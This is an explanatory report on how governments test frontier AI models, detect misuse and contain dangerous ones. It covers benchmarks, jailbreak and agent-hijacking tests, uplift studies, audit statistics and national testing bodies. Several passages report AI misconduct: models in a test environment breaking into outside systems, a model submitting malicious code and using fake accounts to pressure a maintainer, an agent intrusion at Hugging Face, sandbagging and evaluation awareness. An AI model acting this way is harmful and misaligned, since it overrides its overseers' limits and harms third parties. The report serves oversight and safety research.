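# Government capacity to test AI models, detect their misuse and contain dangerous ones

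## What would a government need in order to test AI, detect misuse and stop a dangerous model?

Government capacity over advanced AI is a state's ability to test what AI models can do, notice when people use them to cause harm, and restrict or stop a model that endangers the public. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, when connected to tools such as a browser or a code editor, work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would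 help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

Private companies build and run these models. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, but companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States and employ most of the people who understand frontier AI (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*). So to learn about a model, a government has to ask a company, compel it, or find out from the outside. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test frontier models. The US Commerce Department has a testing center, CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI in 2026. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

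### From training to theft

A model can go through roughly five stages: training, use inside the company that made it, release, use by customers, and copying or theft. The stages overlap, since a company may keep training a model that customers already use.

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through specialised chips, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learns. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the first phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a later phase, the developer rewards some answers and penalises others, partly to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

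Officials can observe the chips used to train a model, and the data centres that house them, from outside, but they can learn little this way about what the model is learning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness, suggested that officials might need to know where the major data centres are and how to shut one down quickly. They could also ask for tests partway through training. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who helped establish the federal AI safety effort, contrasts chip factories, which measure a wafer at each step of production, with frontier AI, which is mostly tested at the end.

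A company's own staff use a new model before the public does, and this is the stage at which a government sees least. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, press reports and outside research, but they have none of these sources for an internal model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes in-house versions that comply with any request, and in-house systems with permission to change code or start new training runs.

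A model can do harm even while it is only in internal use. On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, concluded in August 2026 that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have obliged OpenAI to disclose what had happened. To know about internal use at all, a government would need to require companies to report it, or to place its own staff inside the companies, which IFP recommends.

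Developers can release a model with different degrees of access. They can offer a chat application, let other firms' software send requests to the model, let customers retrain it for their own purposes, or publish its weights. A government or another outside body can test the model shortly before release. A government with the legal power could then delay the release, demand stronger protections or limit the model to vetted customers.

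Once a model has customers, its provider holds most of the evidence of misuse. If the model is hosted, meaning that it stays on the provider's servers and users reach it over the internet, the provider can record requests, block some of them and close accounts. Officials see the results of misuse, such as a hacked hospital, but need the provider's records to connect them to an account. Officials can also test a model by signing up as customers. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers and got workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. Such tests require no one's permission, but they cannot show what the models would do without their safeguards.

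Outsiders can copy or gain access to a model in several ways, and the method affects whether the developer can stop them from using it. A thief who takes the weights has the model itself, though the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. In distillation, a rival creates an imitation by training a new model on the original's answers to a great many questions. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by three US agencies that six China-based firms had done this to American models on a large scale. Outsiders can also use a model without copying it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 a group was using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview with the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic could cut off that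 group's access, which would have been impossible if the group had stolen the weights.

### Three tasks that depend on each other

Testing consists of capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and safeguard tests, which measure how well its protections stop people from getting dangerous help. Detecting misuse means finding the people, companies or states that use a model to harm others or break the law. Containment is any measure that limits who can use a model, what it can reach, or whether it runs. The most extreme measures are withdrawal, which ends the supply of a model, and recall, which also tries to retrieve or disable copies already supplied.

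Officials who want to stop a model need evidence to justify the decision to a court, a minister or a customer. That evidence comes from tests and the provider's records, so they need access. But a company has little reason to grant deep access to an agency that cannot require it. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Testing also depends on detecting misuse and having the power to stop a model. Testers learn which abilities to look for from cases of real misuse, and their results are only advice if nobody has the power to act on them.

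The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be useless or harmful and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Tests do not fully resolve it, because a model's performance before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards. A government therefore needs a way to act on partial evidence and to reverse its decisions if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

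### Power on paper and working capacity

A statute can easily give an official powers that the official's agency lacks the working capacity to use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written largely at research institutions in Beijing, compared 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed or for reporting incidents. Because the comparison was based on public documents, it may omit secret capabilities and include arrangements that exist only in a strategy paper.

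The US government ordered two models offline in June 2026, yet it allocates CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the center's British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In November the center had no permanent leader.

Skilled testers are also in a weak position if the government can't require companies to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the American and British testers early access, and both companies said the testers had found weaknesses in their safeguards. Egan and her co-authors warn that such cooperation is uneven across the industry and could end. They cite a report that lawyers advised one developer against working with the government on weapons-related tests because the results might create liability.

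Working capacity has six parts, and an agency can fail for want of any one.

- Authority is the legal right to demand a test, a record or a shutdown. Without it, a company that declines has ended the matter.
- Access to the model means more than a chat window. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights, the model's internal calculations and permission to retrain it among the things an assessor may need for a confident finding. Without such access, testers may take a well-guarded model for a weak one.
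- Information from companies includes incident reports, internal risk assessments and accounts of how they use their compute. Without it, officials do not know which models exist, let alone which to worry about.
- Skilled staff and equipment are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an evaluator who would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for a single unpublished software flaw to build a realistic hacking test. Without staff and equipment, a government has to take the company's word for the result.
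- Speed covers the whole chain from first report to enforced decision. Without it, the order arrives after the damage, or applies to a model that the company has already replaced.
- Independence means distance from the companies and from politicians with a stake in the answer. Without it, outsiders have no reason to believe a finding, whether it clears a model or condemns it.

These parts can conflict. Deeper access gives testers better evidence but also gives thieves more possible ways in, as the contractor's credentials in the Mythos case showed. A government can act faster when one office writes the standards, runs the tests and makes the decision, but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a criticism that this concentration leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors.

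### Hosted, open-weight and stolen models

All six together would still leave a government with very different options depending on who holds the weights.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The provider and its partners | Anyone with enough computers | The thief and any buyer |
| Who can monitor its use | The provider | Whoever runs each copy | Probably only the thief |
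| Can a fix reach every copy? | Yes, if the provider controls them all | No | No |
| Whom officials can act against | The provider | Download sites, firms that rent out computers, individual wrongdoers | Whoever investigators manage to identify |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Download sites can remove the model, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find it elsewhere. People with some skill can also strip out its refusals. A government therefore has to take most of the measures available to it before release. Afterwards, it can still pursue people who misuse the model and help likely victims protect themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as international because a model released in one country becomes available in all of them.

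The same property also benefits researchers, who can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and users, who can run it without sending their data to anyone. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to respond to the July 2026 intrusion, and ORF Middle East argues that spreading such tools among defenders is a security priority.

A stolen model is worse for a government because the thief has no reputation to protect, may be a foreign intelligence service, and could keep running the copy after the original was shut down.

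### An invented example: the first 72 hours

In this invented case, a company called Corvane runs a hosted model with eleven million users, including several hospitals. A university researcher discovers that, by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, a user can get the model to write working attacks on a controller that water utilities use to run their pumps.

The researcher emails Corvane, whose engineers reproduce the attack in two hours. Kwon and Casper give the deadline for reporting incidents to the government as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Even if the discovery counted as a reportable incident, this whole scenario could be over before an official learned of it. Corvane happens to have a contact at the national testing institute and calls them at hour six.

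By hour 30 the institute has to establish whether the attack works on real equipment, whether models that anyone can download would give the same help, and whether somebody has already used it. It needs a laboratory with the right controllers, earlier test results for other models, and Corvane's logs. Three accounts in the logs obtained working attack code, and one of them leads to a rented server abroad. The institute has no power to demand the customer's name, so it needs the police to do so, and an officer with the right clearance has to be available.

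Corvane could close the three accounts, but others could still use the method. It could block all questions about the controller, but that would also turn away the engineers trying to repair it. Suspending the whole model would be safest against this attack, but it would cut off the hospitals. The institute can recommend a response but can't order one, so a minister must decide, and the minister's lawyers want the finding in writing. At hour 44 the minister orders Corvane to disable the model's agent tools for unverified customers and to filter requests for this kind of attack.

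Corvane makes the change for every user by hour 50. The institute retries the attack and one rewording in twenty still works, so Corvane makes a second change. Meanwhile, the national cyber agency privately warns the water utilities, because the controller's manufacturer needs three weeks to fix the flaw. At hour 70, an official notices that the order doesn't cover the unrestricted version Corvane's engineers use or the copy a partner company runs in another country.

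*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the response to such an incident into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Much of what went right at Corvane was preparation: the telephone number, the laboratory, the stored results and the minister's legal power. With an open-weight model, the same preparation would have led to the same finding by hour 30, but the main step left would have been to warn the water utilities.

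## How is an AI model tested, and what can the result show?

In the Corvane example, the testing institute had a working attack to confirm. Testers usually start with only a new model, a list of harms that worry them, and a few weeks. They can set the model tasks, attack its safeguards, measure how much it helps beginners, run it as an agent inside a sealed-off network, or sample the answers a product already gives its users. No method can certify that a model is safe, but several can give good evidence that one is dangerous.

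### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and a program or a second AI model marks the answers. To measure the model's full ability, testers need a version without the filters on the public version. For a hosted model, only the provider can supply this.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what a government can do without the developer's help. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own cloud servers and finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release. For comparison, it tested versions of American models without their outer layer of safeguards.

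Two of the benchmarks measure hacking. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and the score is the share of possible milestones it reaches. CTF-Archive has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. PortBench measures ordinary software skill, and the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent, each with its standard error. The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

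| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

GLM-5.2 comes last on all three of the harder benchmarks, but the order of the top models depends on the benchmark. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench, far more than chance could explain, and trails it by five points on CTF-Archive, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The mathematics test no longer separates the models. Testers have to keep writing harder benchmarks, which takes more expert time than running an existing one on a new model.

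To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The model scored 800, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

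By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. A developer can choose the benchmarks on which its model does best, and a model can do well on public questions because its training data contained the answers. A government that relied on developers' figures could not guard against either problem.

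By December 2025, Britain's AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. It concluded that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Still, a model that beats experts on tests in these subjects may be of little use to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory.

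### Attacks on safeguards

To test a model's safeguards, testers want the version that the public uses. They first make harmful requests directly, then try jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They can do this with an ordinary account if the company agrees not to close it.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose, and gave them to GLM-5.2 both as written and with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The model refused most of them with or without the jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but state no malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, which allowed conversations of up to 300 messages. If CAISI had used only the openly malicious requests, the model's safeguards would have looked fairly good.

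CAISI also put sensitive biology questions to the models. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. The test did not measure accuracy, so it could overstate the danger of a model that gave long but wrong answers. By contrast, CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they cover only prompting.

Scripts can run tests like these in bulk, but skilled people find more, although they take longer. AISI employs red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and times how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that generally gets around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system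 it tested. The time taken is therefore a more useful result than a pass or fail, because every model would fail. However, the delay protects a model only until someone publishes a working method.

### Controlled studies with beginners

To find out whether a person without training would get further with the model than with a search engine, officials need a controlled study, often called an uplift study. Exams and jailbreaks cannot measure this. The study is designed like a drug trial. Researchers recruit beginners and randomly assign them to work with the model or with the ordinary internet alone. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Markers who do not know who had the model grade the results, and the difference between the groups is the uplift.

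Researchers need a version of the model without safeguards to learn what help it would give someone who had already defeated them. They also need many participants. If 20 percent of beginners would succeed without the model and 40 percent with it, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the model raises success from 5 to 10 percent, the study needs about 430 people in each group. For a laboratory study, researchers also have to pay for benches, materials and supervisors, and the developer may have released a successor before the participants finish.

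A small study that finds no significant uplift may therefore have been too small to find it. Governments are still working out how to run these studies. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, put out draft guidance in November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

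### Agents in closed environments

An agent can fail at one step, try another and keep working for hours, so testers build a practice environment for it. To test hacking, they use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a long attack without human help. The testers need access to a model that can use tools, usually with its cyber safeguards turned off, and engineers who can build the network and keep it isolated.

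AISI tested GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, which each call for one skill, and on cyber ranges, which call for long attacks. On the narrow tasks, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, as CAISI had also found. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. The long attacks were harder for the Chinese model than its results on the narrow tasks suggested, and a government that had used only short tasks would have missed this.

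Its successor, GLM-5.3, went further. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in an evaluation by Irregular, a private security firm. An attacker who can easily try again may need to succeed only once, so the success rate may matter less to them than to a company that wants a dependable assistant.

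A closed test environment also has to contain the model, and one of AISI's failed to do so in July 2026. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

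Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Fewer runs could have missed the behaviour entirely. If its true rate is 21 percent, a team that ran the exercise ten times would see none of it about one time in ten. If the worst case has a true rate of one run in 43, ten runs would miss it about four times in five.

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default during tests, but testers can also connect a model by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises that an evaluation partner had misconfigured. In another test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own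 testing equipment. A government that wants to test dangerous agents therefore needs security staff to watch the tests as well as people who can write them.

### Audits of products in use

An audit can start with only a customer account. The auditor decides which uses matter, writes or collects requests that represent them, submits these to the product and marks the answers. In June 2026, AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It uses questions modelled on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. A few people could run such an audit in days or weeks and repeat it whenever the provider changed the product.

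This kind of audit shows only how the product answers the requests the auditor chooses, while only the provider's logs record what people ask. Nobody can read all the logs of a popular product, but reviewers can search them in stages. Anthropic searched its internal test records this way after the misconfigured exercises. It first looked through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a relevant batch, and then widened the search to about 481 million. A scan that took little compute flagged 9.2 million of these, just under 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An outside auditor who had received only the first 141,000 transcripts would have found three of the four.

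### How many trials are enough

Suppose an auditor submits 300 requests and the product handles every one properly. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of requests gives approximately this upper limit.

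A 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day in a product used a million times a day. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the product could still fail ten times a day. If a model had refused all 30 of CAISI's malicious hacking requests, the upper bound would still have been about 10 percent.

GPT-5.4 mini can produce 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) each for about $1,350, at the price of $4.50 per million output tokens given in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. An expert who spent five minutes marking each answer would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Testers therefore have another model mark the answers, and its mistakes weaken the result. If that model misses half of all failures, a test in which it finds none in 300 answers can show only that the true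 failure rate is at most 2 percent, instead of 1 percent.

The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor draws requests at random from real use. NIST raises this issue in its guidance on the statistics of AI tests, which, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Three hundred requests that officials write themselves are not a random sample of what users ask. If those requests are all rewordings of the same one, they are closer to one trial than to 300.

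### Why attackers are not random trials

Attackers deliberately search for failures that ordinary users may find only by accident. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation reassured the auditor. After Corvane's first fix, one rewording in twenty still worked, and at that rate an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

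Real attackers succeed more often than an estimate that assumes independent attempts would suggest, because they learn from each refusal, reuse whatever nearly worked and share what they find. Once a universal jailbreak is circulating, the average failure rate across all users is almost useless for estimating the rate among people who have it.

A test that uses only published attacks can miss weaknesses that tailored attacks expose, as CAISI's tests of agent hijacking show. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, and an agent that reads it carries them out. CAISI tried 31 published attacks, and none of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that tried one candidate attack after another to find ones tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed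 American ones.

For deliberate misuse, the effort an attack takes is a better measure than a failure rate. But that measure also depends on the testers, since a team that gives up after a day doesn't know whether a second day of work would have succeeded.

### What a low score leaves open

If a model builds a working attack in a test, it has the ability to do so, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers used a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI notes that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, tools and computing budgets. It first reproduces some of the developer's published results to catch mistakes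 in its own set-up, but this check cannot reveal an ability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out.

A model might also perform below its ability in a test. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, reports AISI's finding that models can sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompt them to. As of its December 2025 trends report, AISI had found no evidence of models doing so unprompted.

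Results also go out of date. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI then found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2, and by mid-September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first. A hosted model can change without getting a new name, because its provider can retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or adjust its filters. Even an open-weight model's results can depend on how it is run. CAISI warns that the same tests, especially the safeguard tests, might have given different results on Z.ai's own service.

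Someone then has to decide what score is too high, because ExploitBench does not specify whether a model becomes a danger to hospitals at 21 percent, 57 percent or some other score. Some would set the limit by what a model can do in absolute terms, and others by what it adds to the tools attackers already have. The second approach makes the CAISI and AISI estimates of how many months open models lag behind the leading ones important, since a model that only matches free ones adds little. It also lets the limit rise with every open release, so a level of ability that once caused alarm could come to count as normal.

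Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It then asks participating developers to show it those models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order has no public definition of "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outside experts from correcting the threshold.

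### When a model suspects a test

Models often infer that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model treats its situation as a test in a way that shapes a real choice. Reviewers used tools that read the model's internal calculations, and a judge model then scored the transcripts. This was true of 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in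 which direction. That criticism seems right, although the effect on behaviour is harder to measure than the awareness itself. How much the 43 percent figure matters depends on how much the model would have behaved differently without that awareness.

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 through it again. The model's written reasoning frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In this study the idea of a test went along with worse behaviour, and models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues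 advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. Another good result on the same kind of test would not settle the disagreement, because the model may have recognised that test too.

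### Decisions on imperfect evidence

Tests are more useful for warning that a model is dangerous than for certifying that it is safe. A good result may reflect weak testers, a lucky sample or a model that recognised the test, and an official who relies on it may be worse off than one who knows that nobody has checked. Most of these problems do not affect a bad result, so they are a much weaker reason not to spend money on tests that might reveal a danger. If a model builds an attack during a test, testers know that it can do so, even if they are unsure what else it might do.

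In spring 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete, sophisticated software attacks by itself. The company did not know how often the model would fail, or everything else it could do, but it knew enough to hold back a general release and give the model to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

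Anthropic made the decision itself, using its own evidence, and gained a limited amount of time. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, it judged that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had similarly strong abilities. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the comparison, but CAISI had reached much the same view of the model's abilities 12 days earlier.

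## Which government bodies test AI models today, and what access do they have?

CAISI could assess GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission because Z.ai had published the weights. To test an unreleased Claude or GPT model, an agency needs the developer's cooperation, which only some governments can require. The European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market and fine a provider that refuses. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public until its provider submits a safety assessment. CAISI and AISI have tested dozens of frontier models between them, but they cannot require developers to give them access.

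| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | CAISI; the National Security Agency for a classified hacking test | AISI | The Commission's AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Legal basis | Agreements with companies; an executive order of June 2026 | Agreements with companies | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Generative AI rules of 2023 |
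| Staff | CAISI: less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | 36 in the evaluation unit | No separate public figure |
| Budget | CAISI: $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget | No separate public figure |
| Access | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Unreleased models, if the company agrees | Documents, the model itself, source code | The provider's own test results, data records, the service itself |
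| May a company refuse? | Yes | Yes | No, if the model is on the EU market | No, if it serves the Chinese public |
| What the public sees | Assessments of Chinese open-weight models, and guidance | Research and many test results | Confirmation that requests and tests exist | The names of registered services |

### CAISI's access, money and leadership

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under a new name in June 2025. No statute sets out its duties. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

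By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies can take part. This access is good, but it lasts only as long as the developers agree to it. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

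CAISI has little money to use this access. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its $10 million appropriation and one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AISI has almost six times that. ABC News counts only the appropriation and puts CAISI's funding at one-eighth of AISI's. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year. CAISI's whole appropriation would buy between 100 and 200 unpublished software flaws at the prices an evaluator quoted to Axios. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. The drafters of a broader bill proposed $100 million, but House rules kept members from adding more than $20 million to the smaller bill.

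CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting director since then. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the vacancy dangerous because American and Chinese models were improving so fast. The technical staff have a better reputation than the turnover might suggest. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's language models, is the center's head of AI safety.

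CAISI still publishes some research, but since June it has released no assessment devoted to an American model. According to NIST's list of the center's publications, it has released assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since then, a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, guidance on responding to incidents during training, and the draft on uplift studies. American models appear only as comparisons, as in the GLM-5.2 results. Two press accounts are therefore slightly too broad. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and in November ABC News described a center that had stopped publishing its research. The Chinese assessments have also become narrower. Khanna cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had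 asked for that research.

### The classified test under Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was publishing less, the White House gave the main role in a new testing scheme to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design the scheme. NIST, which includes CAISI, only had to be consulted.

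A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability and consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early to help them defend critical infrastructure.

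Each of these steps is voluntary. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gives the government a week still takes part. Under the order, this part cannot be interpreted as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define the category narrowly, or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order leaves unclear who would do the technical work and what resources they would have.

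Another gap in the scheme is that the benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make biological weapons would not be "covered". CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, but with a fraction of the NSA's resources.

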